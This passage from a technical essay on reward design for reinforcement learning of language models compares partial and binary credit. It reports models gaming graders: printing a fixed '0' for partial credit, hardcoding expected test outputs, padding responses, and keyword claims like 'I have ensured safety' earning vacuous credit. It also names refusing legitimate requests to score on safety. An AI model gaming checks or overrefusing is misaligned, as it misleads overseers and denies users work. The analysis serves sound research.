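where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $V$ is the policy's average reward. The rate is therefore the response's probability multiplied by its advantage. A response that the policy rarely produces changes slowly, however good it is.

In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. The policy starts with a probability of 0.05 for the best response and 0.5 for the mediocre one. The average reward at the start is 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0, so the rates are:

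| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Each bad one | 0.15 | −1 | −1 | −0.15 |

The logit of the mediocre response grows eight times as fast as that of the best one. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, the best response becomes less likely at first, even though it has the highest reward.

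The policy then gets stuck. As the mediocre response becomes almost certain, the average reward approaches 0.8 and that response's advantage shrinks to nearly zero, so training barely changes its probability. The best response still has an advantage of about 0.2, but the policy now produces it so rarely that its logit hardly moves.

If the mediocre response instead gets a reward of −1, the average reward at the start is −0.9. The best response then has an advantage of 1.9, and its logit rises at a rate of 0.095 while the logits of all other responses fall. In the simulation, the policy moved directly to the best response. Results under the two rewards differed most when the best response was rarest at the start.

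Shang and colleagues prove that the delay grows without limit as the initial probability $p$ of the best response approaches zero. With the mediocre reward, the time needed to get close to the maximum reward is at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$. When the mediocre response gets the lowest reward, the time is at most proportional to $p^{-1}$.

The proof establishes a weaker effect than "arbitrarily long" may suggest. Learning is slow in both cases when the best response is rare, and the ratio between the two bounds grows only as $p^{-1/13}$. Making the best response a million times rarer increases that ratio by a factor of about 3. The actual slowdown could be larger, because the proof gives a lower bound on one learning time and an upper bound on the other.

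The theorem also assumes a fairly special starting point. When the mediocre response earns a reward of 0.8, the bad responses can have a combined probability of at most 8% and the best response must be very rare, so the policy must already give the mediocre response a probability of about 90% or more. The simulations show a similar delay when that probability starts at 50%, including when the policy learns from sampled responses rather than exact averages.

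An earlier section considered setting the reward for partial success to what the outcome is worth to the person who set the task. In this example, the mediocre response is worth 0.8, but training reaches the best response sooner when the mediocre one gets a reward of −1. The reward that most accurately reflects an outcome's value may therefore not be the best one for training the policy.

The effect of partial credit depends on how similar the mediocre and best responses are, and the calculation above assumes that they have nothing in common. If training on the mediocre response also raises the logit of the best one, the policy's shift toward the mediocre response need not be a problem. If the two are extremely similar, the policy may need the partial reward to reach the best response. If training on one lowers the logit of the other, the delay in reaching the best response is longer than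 in the theorem, and the policy may never reach it.

Giving the same partial reward to two programs that each pass nine tests out of ten could help learning in one case and delay it in the other. One program may fail only on an empty list and need just one more line, and training on it also teaches most of the correct solution. The other may try every possibility, run out of time on large inputs, and need a completely different method.

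### One instruction or both

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on language models by adding two instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. One instruction, for example, was to start the response with a verb. All the prompts in a dataset had the same pair of instructions. With partial credit, a response got 0.5 for each instruction it followed. With a binary reward, it got 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

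One set of experiments used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow two instructions, with 96 responses per prompt. When the model initially followed the two about equally often, partial credit and a binary reward both tended to work well. When one instruction was noticeably easier, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the binary reward could teach both. Experiments with two other small models gave similar results.

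The binary reward was much less reliable, however. In the setting where partial credit got stuck, the binary reward taught both instructions in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither. The outcome depended on whether the policy happened to produce enough full successes early in training. It varied even between runs with the same random seed, because of tiny differences in how the GPUs carried out the computation.

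The better reward depends on how much following only one instruction is worth. Suppose a model trained with partial credit always learns to follow one of two instructions, while a model trained with the binary reward learns to follow both in half of runs and neither in the rest. The two rewards have the same expected value if following one instruction is worth half as much as following both, but the binary reward is better if following only one is worthless. A developer who can do several runs also has a reason to prefer the binary reward, because a failed run is easy to recognize and repeat.

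The appendix describes exceptions in which partial credit quickly taught the policy both instructions in a pair, even though one was much easier at the start. With a binary reward, the policy sometimes learned both of these instructions too and sometimes failed, often when it almost never followed both at the start. So the initial difference in difficulty is not enough to predict which reward will work better. The experiments also do not show how common each result is, because Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and published the ones they considered representative.

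### Credit for programs that merely run

A policy can also earn partial credit without making any progress on the task. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried a partial reward when training their model to write Lua, another less common language. A program that passed every test got 1, and a program that ran without errors but produced a wrong output got 0.2. During training, average reward from partial credit rose faster than average reward from full successes. The model often described its answer as a draft and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

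The scores below compare two models trained on this partial reward with one trained on a binary reward. They count only programs that pass every test.

| Reward | Separate benchmark (LiveCodeBench) | Held-out problems from the training source |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| Partial credit, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| Partial credit, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

Partial credit clearly hurt performance on the held-out problems. The evidence from the separate benchmark is weaker, because two other binary-reward runs with the same group size and temperature (how randomly the model chooses its words) scored 19.9% and 21.6% on it. Both models trained with partial credit also did much better on that benchmark than the original model, which scored 11%. Partial credit seems to have made training less effective without preventing the model from learning.

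Printing a fixed string could earn the model more reward than a real attempt. A program that prints "0" earns 0.2 almost every time. Suppose a real attempt passes all the tests 5% of the time, produces a wrong output 45% of the time, and crashes otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.14, which is less than the program that prints "0" earns.

Lowering the partial reward to 0.02 would solve this problem on average, since the real attempt would then earn 0.059. But it would not help with problems that the model never solves. If three out of four programs crash and one prints "0", GRPO gives that program an advantage of +1.73 whether the partial reward is 0.2 or 0.02. A smaller partial reward therefore has the least effect on the problems for which developers most want partial credit.

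Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which are the examples given with the problem. The model was again likely to exploit the reward, for instance by writing the expected outputs directly into the program, so they chose a binary reward instead.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, proposed a more generous schedule for Python programs:

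| Stage reached | Reward for function |
|---|---|
| Not valid Python | 0 |
| Valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes $k$ of $T$ tests | $0.6 + 0.4\,k/T$ |

The schedule is based on mistakes found in programs written by other models. In about 60% of the failures the output was wrong, and in about 25% the program printed nothing. For example, a program might read a number and double it but never print the result. This mistake takes one line to fix, yet a binary reward gives the program the same score as one with a syntax error.

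But a program that only prints "0" gets 0.6 on this schedule, three times the partial reward that caused trouble in the Lua experiment. Its total reward would be even higher. The total weights function at 0.6 and security, as assessed by an automatic scanner for risky code, at 0.4. Printing "0" is secure, so the program would receive 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76, and solving the problem would add only 0.24.

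The experiment was too small to show whether the schedule works. Sijwali and Saha trained three versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and tested each on 20 prompts. The best version wrote valid Python for 60% of them, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning, but the other two did so for only 15% and 25%. The best version passed at least one test on only one prompt, and the others passed none. Sijwali and Saha did not compare the schedule with a binary reward, but they list that comparison among the next steps for what they call a pilot study.

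### Credit for tests passed in order

Partial credit is harder to exploit if it depends on passing tests that the model cannot see. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, compared three rewards of this kind for competition problems. The grader runs the tests in a fixed order. Let $k$ be the number of tests a program passes before its first failure, and $T$ the total number of tests. The rewards are:

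$$r_{\text{pass-or-fail}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{linear}} = \frac{k}{T} \qquad r_{\text{squared}} = \left(\frac{k}{T}\right)^2$$

A program that passes the first five of ten tests and then fails the sixth gets 0 under an all-or-nothing reward, 0.5 under the linear reward and 0.25 under the squared reward. Each additional test passed adds 0.1 to the linear reward. Under the squared reward, the first test adds 0.01 and the last adds 0.19.

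Counting only the tests passed before the first failure reduces the reward for guessing. Suppose every test has the answer "yes" or "no", with equal probability. A program that always prints "yes" passes about half the tests, so rewarding the share of tests passed would give it about 0.5. But on average it passes only one test before its first failure, so with ten tests its expected reward is about 0.1 under the linear formula and 0.03 under the squared one. However, a program that fails only the first test gets nothing, although it may be nearly correct.

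Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write solutions and improve its own earlier ones. They tested it on two versions of LiveCodeBench, first allowing a single attempt per problem and then letting it revise its solution over up to 16 rounds.

| Reward | Version 5, single attempt | Version 6, single attempt | Version 5, with revision | Version 6, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
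| No further training | 62.7% | 55.2% | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| Pass-or-fail | 64.2% | 55.4% | 70.6% | 61.4% |
| Linear | 68.2% | 59.9% | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| Squared | 70.4% | 61.6% | 76.0% | 67.8% |

The pass-or-fail reward hardly improved single-attempt scores and slightly lowered scores with revision. The linear reward raised scores 3.5 to 4.5 points above pass-or-fail, and squaring added another 1.7 to 2.7 points. This is the clearest evidence here that partial credit can help, since only the reward differed between the trained models. The table does not show how much results would vary between repeated training runs, so the smaller advantage of squaring is less certain than that of partial credit over pass-or-fail.

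Fu and colleagues explain that the squared reward still lets the model learn from problems it cannot solve completely, while giving it little reward for passing only the early tests. For example, suppose one program in a GRPO group of four passes all ten tests, one passes five before failing, and two fail immediately. With the linear reward, the program that passes five has an advantage of +0.30, as in the earlier GRPO example. With the squared reward, its advantage is −0.15, so training makes it less likely.

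If a half-successful program is grouped with three complete failures, its advantage is +1.73 under both formulas. The squared reward can therefore encourage partial solutions when the group contains nothing better and discourage them when it contains a full success. This may reduce the risk of getting stuck that Shang and colleagues describe, at least for problems the policy sometimes solves.

### When partial credit is likely to help

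*Agnostics* and *RefineRL* reached opposite conclusions, although both used GRPO to train Qwen models with 4 billion parameters on competition problems. The most likely reason is that they gave partial credit for different things. A program can run without errors even if it has nothing to do with the problem, but it usually has to solve some of the problem to pass a series of hidden tests. The studies also differed in other ways, including that the model in *RefineRL* reasoned at length before answering, while *Agnostics* switched reasoning off. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of partial credit with everything else held fixed.

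A developer can check for this weakness before training by writing a few responses that don't attempt the task and running them through the grader. If a program that prints "0" scores 0.6, the reward needs to change. The same check is useful for vague criteria. A text of exactly 200 words fully meets a summary's length criterion even if it never mentions the report, so the grader should not give credit for length alone.

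Developers can also measure in advance how often the model fully succeeds, by sampling its responses. If thousands of attempts produce no success, a binary reward provides no training signal, and the developer needs partial credit, easier problems or better prompts. If a few percent of attempts succeed, a binary reward may work, and the risk of settling for mediocre responses becomes a stronger argument against partial credit. But a reasonable success rate does not guarantee that a binary reward is best. In *RefineRL*, the model solved about 40% of the training problems on its first attempt, and the pass-or-fail reward still did worst.

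The best reward may also change during training. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues on models that almost never succeed fully at the start. Training these models with partial credit and then switching to a binary reward worked better than using a binary reward throughout. Partial credit first makes full successes common enough to learn from, and after the switch, partial successes no longer earn any reward.

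All of these experiments trained models with at most 8 billion parameters. Stronger models succeed more often on the same tasks, so they would lack full successes mainly on harder problems, where they might again learn nothing from a binary reward.

The similarity between partial and full successes is harder to measure, but it may be greater when criteria are vague. A summary of 230 words can be nearly identical to one of 205, and a policy that often writes 230 words will probably write 210 now and then, so rewarding the borderline summary is unlikely to lead the policy away from the clear success. The risk is greater if borderline and clear successes need different approaches. For instance, a research plan that is borderline "original" because it slightly varies a standard experiment may have little in common with a clearly original one. If the policy produces such variations easily and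 original plans almost never, partial credit could teach it to keep writing variations.

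## How steps and slopes in a reward change the incentive near the boundary

If a grader rejects summaries of more than 220 words, cutting one word from a summary of 221 raises its reward from 0 to 1, while cutting one from a summary of 250 changes nothing. If the reward instead falls steadily from 1 at 205 words to 0 at 255, either cut adds 0.02. Neither reward depends on whether the cut word was a superfluous adjective or the "nearly" that made a finding accurate.

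The shape of a reward determines where small changes produce large gains in score, including changes that don't improve the outcome. It also affects whether a policy learns a cautious or a risky method.

### Small gains near a pass mark

A simple model, invented as an illustration, gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose the grader sees a score

$$s = q + c + e$$

where $q$ is the response's real quality from 0 to 1, $c$ is cosmetic improvement, such as confident wording that makes the response look better but no more useful, and $e$ is a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. A step gives a reward of 1 if the score is at least 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A line gives a reward equal to the score, up to a maximum of 1.

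Without polish, a response of quality 0.7 passes the step half the time. Polish worth 0.01 raises the score by a fifth of a standard deviation and the chance of passing to about 58%. The expected reward rises by 0.08, eight times as much as under the linear reward.

| Real quality | Gain from 0.01 of polish, step | Gain from 0.01 of polish, line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Under 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.013 | 0.01 |
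| 0.65 | 0.053 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.079 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | Under 0.001 | 0.01 |

Both rules give a total reward of 1 for going from 0 to 1. The step gives nearly all of it between 0.6 and 0.8, while the line spreads it evenly. The squared reward from the *RefineRL* experiments falls between the two because its gains grow steadily toward 1.

So which rule rewards polish more depends on how the quality of the policy's responses is distributed. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gain from 0.01 of polish is about 0.01 under both rules. If quality follows a bell curve centered on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average gain under the step is about 0.036. If the curve is centered on 0.4, the average gain under the step is about 0.001.

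The grader sees only the sum of quality and polish, so 0.01 of real improvement earns exactly as much as 0.01 of polish. Neither shape favors honest work over an equally large cosmetic change. They differ when the changes have different sizes. Suppose polish can add 0.05 and a real repair adds 0.20:

| Starting quality | Change | Gain, step | Gain, line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Polish | 0.00 | 0.05 |
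| 0.40 | Repair | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.67 | Polish | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 0.67 | Repair | 0.73 | 0.20 |

With a linear reward, polish always earns a quarter as much as the repair. With a step reward, polish earns about half as much as the repair when the work is just below the pass mark. Far below the mark, the step reward gives nothing for polish, but it also gives almost nothing for the repair.

### Noise turns a step into a slope

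Even with a step, the expected reward in this model rises gradually around 0.7, because the grader makes errors. Without errors, a tiny improvement would earn a response just below 0.7 the full reward. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, improving a response from 0.70 to 0.71 adds 0.34 to its expected reward. The same improvement adds 0.08 when the standard deviation is 0.05, and 0.02 when it is 0.2.

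Disagreement among graders has the same effect if the reward is the share who pass the response. Suppose each grader has a sharp pass mark and the marks are spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.8. The average reward then rises gradually over that range, by 0.05 for each 0.01 of quality. A majority vote makes the step sharper. If nine graders each have an independent error of 0.05, an extra 0.01 of quality at the pass mark raises the chance of a majority by about 0.19, compared with 0.08 for a single grader.

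Developers have better ways to create a slope than using a noisy grader. If a response at the boundary receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, its expected reward is the same as if it always received 0.5, but the random rewards make the policy updates noisier. Some grading errors are also systematic, and a policy can learn to produce whatever an AI judge consistently overrates.

GRPO can also remove part of the difference between the two shapes, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a large group of responses that all have quality 0.7, that standard deviation is 0.5 under the step and 0.05 on the line. An extra 0.01 of polish raises a response's expected advantage by 0.08/0.5 = 0.16 under the step and by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 on the line, so the eightfold difference in reward disappears. If all the responses have quality 0.5, the line still gives 0.2, but the step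 gives almost nothing because nearly every response fails.

Under GRPO, a linear reward can push a policy toward small cosmetic gains about as hard as a step does at its boundary, and it can do so at every level of quality, so it is not always the gentler rule. The push is weaker when the responses differ a lot in real quality. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it falls from 0.2 to about 0.05.

### A safe method and a bold one

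Suppose a client wants a slow program to run ten times as fast, and an agent can try two methods. The safe one stores results that the program would otherwise compute again. It always gets halfway to the target. The bold one replaces the whole algorithm, which reaches the target 40% of the time and otherwise leaves the program broken. The expected reward depends on the credit for getting halfway:

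| Credit for a half-success | Safe method | Bold method | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (line) | 0.5 | 0.4 | Safe |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Neither |
| 0.25 (squared) | 0.25 | 0.4 | Bold |
| 0 (binary) | 0 | 0.4 | Bold |

The reward favors the bold method when its chance of full success exceeds the credit for a half-success. With a credit of 0.5, the bold method must work more than half the time. Partial credit for failed attempts lowers this threshold. If a failed rewrite earns 0.2 on average, a bold method that works 40% of the time has an expected reward of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is more than the safe method's 0.5.

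The safe method is right if half the speedup gives the client half the benefit. The bold method is right if the program has to finish overnight and only the full speedup makes that possible. It can also be right when half the speedup has some value, provided that failures are easy to detect and attempts are easy to repeat. Three independent attempts at the rewrite produce at least one success 78% of the time, and the client can discard the broken versions.

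The answer changes again if a broken program harms the client as much as a fast one helps. The bold method then has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is worse than doing nothing, but its expected binary reward is still 0.4. To correct this, the reward for failure has to be −1, because no choice of credit for half-successes will fix it.

The rewrite's 40% success rate may also rise with training. If it could reach 70%, graded credit would eventually favor the rewrite. But a policy that stops attempting the rewrite early, as in the experiments where partial credit caused training to stall, won't get the training it needs to improve.

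A step favors risk when a policy is below the pass mark and certainty when it is above. In the model with a pass mark of 0.7, a response certain to have quality 0.6 passes 2% of the time, while a gamble between 0.5 and 0.7 at even odds passes 25% of the time. A response certain to have quality 0.8 passes 98% of the time, but an even gamble between 0.7 and 0.9 passes only 75% of the time. In both cases, the line gives the gamble and the certain response the same expected reward.

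### Smooth and bumpy laws

Legal scholars have argued about the same choice in punishment. The law professor Adam Kolber introduced the terms "smooth" and "bumpy" in a 2014 article, *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*, and applied them to crime in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016). In the later article, he defines a relationship as smooth if a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. It is bumpy if a gradual change sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch.

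In Arkansas, for example, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence, with no difference between 100 feet and 900, but selling them at 1,001 feet adds nothing. Kolber argues that the leading theories of punishment are smooth. Whether punishment is meant to give offenders what they deserve or to prevent crime, a slightly worse or more dangerous offender should generally get a slightly longer sentence. Bumpy laws round the right sentence to an available option, and this "rounding error" can amount to years in prison. Segev, in *Continuity in Morality and Law*, calls the general form of this reasoning the Continuity Argument: morality is usually continuous, and the law should usually track morality, so the law should often be continuous.

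Kolber separates the shape of a penalty from the precision of the rule. A legislature could attach a flat or graduated fine to a precise rule against "driving above sixty miles per hour" or to a vague one against "driving at an unsafe speed." Similarly, changing "about 200 words" to "at most 220 words" makes the rule precise but keeps the step in the reward, while changing the step to a slope leaves "about 200 words" as vague as before.

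His example of a speeding fine also shows how steps and slopes affect incentives. Under a flat fine of $100, a driver going 80 in a 60 zone saves nothing by slowing to 75. If the fine is $10 for each mile per hour over the limit, the driver saves $50.

Kolber accepts that some bumps are worthwhile because they make cases easier to decide, limit officials' discretion and give people clear notice of what is forbidden. The first two reasons also apply to human graders, who may find a pass or fail quicker to give than a number, and easier to give consistently. The third matters little in training, since there is no duty to give a policy fair notice.

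### Cases that do not line up

Katz, a legal scholar, and Sandroni, an economist, reply directly to Kolber in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* (2021). They reject the idea that a case sixty percent of the way to self-defense should get sixty percent of the treatment. Katz had already discussed the law's either/or character in a 2011 book, as one of its four puzzles, according to Ferzan's (2012) review, *Why the Law Is So Perverse*. Katz and Sandroni now argue that graded treatment requires someone to put the borderline cases in order, which is usually impossible.

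The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott gives an example of two borderline crowds. One is a thousand people scattered across Hyde Park, and the other is six angry people shouting outside a government building. Seven people outside the building would be more of a crowd than six. But the seven do not seem more of a crowd than the thousand, and the six do not seem less of one. No single scale from 0 to 1 can respect all three judgments, because if the seven scored no higher than the thousand, and the thousand no higher than the six, the seven could not score higher than the six.

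Katz and Sandroni find the same problem in legal concepts such as negligence. Ranking negligent acts by the harm they risk gives a different order from ranking them by how far that harm exceeds the benefit. They also describe an 1818 dispute, with simplified figures. A buyer paid $5,000 in advance for cotton priced at $10,000, the market price fell to $7,000, and the seller never delivered. The buyer wanted the $5,000 back. The seller offered $2,000, since delivery would have left the buyer $3,000 worse off. The parties might well have settled for half of the disputed $3,000, but a court would not order that, because neither side's argument supports it. Similarly, Williams claims that a price of 0.75 is wrong on both sharpenings of "red".

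The objection applies more strongly to criteria such as "original" or "engaging", and to rubrics that do not specify how to trade off their criteria. It does not apply to a criterion with only one relevant dimension, such as length.

Even there, it is a weak argument for binary rewards, since pass/fail verdicts also rank cases. A grader who counts the seven people as a crowd but not the thousand has ranked them, and has put them much further apart than scores of 0.6 and 0.5 would. Katz and Sandroni concede a similar point about a committee that unanimously accepts three job candidates and rejects ninety, but disagrees about seven. They think hiring either three or ten is easy to justify, but choosing between those numbers is "rather ad hoc". A court can give a verdict without claiming to measure anything, but a training algorithm uses every reward as a measurement, whether or not the grader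 meant it as one.

### Paying for what the grader can measure

In the boundary model, polish takes no effort, but effort put into one thing often leaves less for another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not measure. In their model, the critics can be right, and a fixed salary can be better than any bonus.

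Suppose the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus on task 1 has the numerator

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more work on each task. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of task 2 that each extra unit of task 1 displaces. If test preparation and other teaching are each worth 1 per unit, and each extra unit of preparation displaces 0.4 units of other teaching, its net value is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If other teaching is worth 2.5 times as much as preparation, the net value and the best bonus are both zero. If the two tasks make each other easier, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be larger. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

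The worker's pay in this model is linear, with a fixed sum plus a constant rate for measured output. Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown earlier that linear pay is optimal when a worker continuously chooses how hard to work and can see the results so far. A step might do worse. For example, a salesperson with a monthly target has no further reason to sell that month after reaching it or falling hopelessly behind.

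But a linear reward does not stop workers from neglecting unmeasured work. Their model's remedies are to weaken the incentive, restrict competing activities or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. They also note that if workers can manipulate the measure, the employer should weigh the waste this causes against the real work the incentive produces. In the boundary model, a developer has to consider how much of a rise in score will be $c$ and how much will be $q$, whether the reward is a step or a slope.

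### Bunching at tax thresholds

Tax research provides large-scale evidence of how people respond to steps and slopes. In *Bunching*, a review of this research, Kleven (2016) distinguishes kinks, where the slope of a schedule changes, from notches, where its level jumps. A pass mark is a notch, while the sloping scale for "about 200 words" has only kinks, at 205 and 255 words.

In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Entering a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. If the rate were, for example, 5% for incomes up to 100,000 rupees and 7% for incomes above that, someone who earned 100,000 would keep 95,000, but someone who earned 101,000 would keep only 93,930. Anyone who earned more than 100,000 but less than about 102,150 would keep less than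 someone who earned 100,000.

Kleven and Waseem found large clusters of self-employed people just below every notch and too few just above. The pattern was weaker among wage earners. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose an alternative schedule that in effect replaced each notch with two kinks. The clusters at the old notches vanished, and the kinks produced at most small, statistically insignificant clusters.

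This is good evidence that the jump itself caused the bunching. The taxpayers were not especially sensitive to tax rates. For the self-employed, a 10% rise in the share of extra income they could keep would raise reported income by only about 1 to 3%. A jump like this can produce a large response even from people who respond weakly to gradual incentives.

Kinks can cause bunching too. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American tax credit for low-paid workers, but only among the self-employed. He also found some bunching at the point where income tax begins, but none at any other kink. A simple model of tax evasion can account for these results, so people may have adjusted the income they reported rather than the income they earned.

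The Pakistani data show both real changes in earnings and relabeling of income, which correspond to real quality and polish. Kleven and Waseem estimate that about two-thirds of wage earners' response was a real change in earnings. But they also found a cluster just below another threshold, where people paid the higher self-employed tax rates if more than half of their income came from self-employment. People in that cluster had shifted income from one category to the other. A threshold can encourage real effort, relabeling or both, depending on which is easier.

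### Where trained models differ from people

Taxpayers often fail to respond to notches even when they would gain by it. Where earning less would have left people with more money and more free time, about 90% of wage earners and 50–80% of the self-employed still did not reduce their earnings. Such mistakes were rarer among people who had filed before, and Kleven and Waseem attribute many of them to inattention and misunderstanding. Neither limits how a policy in training reacts to a step in its reward, because every scored response can change its parameters. Even a small advantage can build up over thousands of updates, whether or not the policy represents the rule.

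Policy gradient training depends on responses the policy has produced, so a pass mark that none of them reach has no effect on training. A taxpayer, by contrast, can read about a threshold and plan for it. A policy whose prompt includes the rubric is more like the taxpayer, because the rubric can steer its first attempt toward the mark.

People also cluster at thresholds because going further has a downside for them. A policy faces no such downside unless the developer adds one, such as a penalty for length or for moving away from the starting policy. Without a penalty, a policy that reaches the pass mark in the boundary model can still gain reward by improving until it passes nearly every time. If each additional 0.01 of quality carried a penalty of 0.01, reward would peak at a quality of about 0.80, where the step's gain falls to the same amount. Bunching in a trained model's scores should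 therefore appear somewhat above the pass mark, and further above it when the grader is noisy.

Another difference is that a worker may dislike risk and choose the safe method even when the riskier one has higher expected pay. The usual training objective is expected reward, so a policy has no comparable reason to prefer a certain 0.5 to a 60% chance of 1.

Finally, the fixed salary has no direct counterpart in training a policy. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy some work for its own sake, so a teacher without a bonus still teaches, but a policy that gets the same reward for everything learns nothing. The nearest equivalent is to leave a badly measured criterion out of the reward and rely on what the policy learned before, although training on the other criteria may erode it. Halving every reward does not weaken the incentive under GRPO. To reduce the pressure on one criterion,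 the developer has to lower its weight relative to the others or strengthen the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

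## Exploitation of vaguely worded criteria in rubric-based training

Suppose a report found that a new delivery route cut fuel costs by 12%, and the rubric for summaries of the report includes the criterion "mentions the finding on fuel costs". A summary could omit this finding but still include the sentence "The report also considers the implications for fuel costs." That sentence mentions the topic without telling the reader what the report found, so it is hard to say whether the summary meets the criterion.

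A policy that writes such a sentence by chance will learn to repeat it if the sentence earns credit. The sentence can earn credit in three ways, which need different remedies.

If the sentence is a genuine borderline case, a careful grader gives it 0.5. The policy can then learn to keep writing sentences like it, because a few empty words earn half the credit. The grader has made no mistake, but the reward is higher than the sentence's value to the client.

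Alternatively, the sentence clearly fails, but its wording persuades the grader that it is borderline or even adequate. "This summary covers every finding, including fuel costs" might have that effect. A better grader would fix this error.

The policy can also collect partial credit on many criteria. If the reward is an equally weighted mean over the five findings, five empty sentences that score 0.5 each earn a total reward of 0.5. A summary that states two findings fully and omits the other three earns only 0.4, although it gives the client more information.

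### Linguistic reward hacking

Shan and Shao use the term "linguistic reward hacking" for cases where a policy exploits gaps in the meaning of a criterion, so that its responses fit the literal wording but not the intention. They attribute the problem to ambiguity and to criteria that state what to evaluate but not how. A policy can pad its responses to seem complete, or sacrifice one criterion for another, for example by refusing legitimate requests to score well on safety. It can also repeat the rubric's keywords, as in "I have ensured safety", without doing what they describe.

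They present this account as their own synthesis of the literature, not an established finding, and some of the studies they cite support it better than others. For padding, they cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who showed that a policy trained against a reward model first improves and then gets worse by a more reliable measure. Those reward models applied no written criteria, so the result concerns over-optimization in general. Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI is more relevant because it trains a model on written principles, and too much of that training led to boilerplate and overly harsh responses. Experiments that train policies on rubrics provide more direct evidence.

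### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a high score on a criterion when the response lacks the information or action that the criterion requires. In one example, a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to attend checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only notes that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met. The response is arguably a borderline success if the criterion reads "considers the patient's location", but it clearly fails if the criterion reads "asks for the patient's location".

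Fan and Yoon tested whether credit depends on the required content, using 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each response, one with only the content that met the criterion removed and one with only the generic statements removed. The table shows how often two AI judges still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
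|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A perfect judge would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some responses, but that could hardly explain figures this high.

Such errors can reverse the training signal. Suppose the location criterion is worth 0.3 of the reward. One response asks for the location and scores 0.6. A second does not ask but gets the credit anyway, which raises its score from 0.3 to 0.6. Two others score 0.4 each. Under GRPO, the second response has an advantage of +1, the same as the response that asked. Without the error, its advantage would be −1.15, and training would make it less likely.

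In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. The sentence about fuel costs might get 0.7 for satisfaction but only 0.1 for content, so it would get 0.1. The method also rewrites unclear criteria and adjusts their weights during training. On some tasks, a small model answers multiple-choice questions using only the response. If the response said only that the report "considers the implications for fuel costs," the answer to a question about how much they fell could not be determined from it.

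The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test based on medical abstracts, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points for three models compared with GRPO and a fixed rubric. But it beat the best of three other training algorithms by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. Those algorithms change how a policy learns from its rewards, not how a judge assigns them, so much of the gain over GRPO may be achievable without reducing vacuous credit.

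Removing the checks for content and evidence lowered one model's score by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, and a related model's score by 2.6 points on a dental X-ray test. Keeping the criteria and weights fixed lowered the scores more, by 3.2 and 4.4 points. Clearer criteria alone do not explain the improvement, because training a fresh model on the final rubric recovered only 5% of the gain on HealthBench-Hard and 21% on the dental test. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

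### Training scores that rise while quality falls

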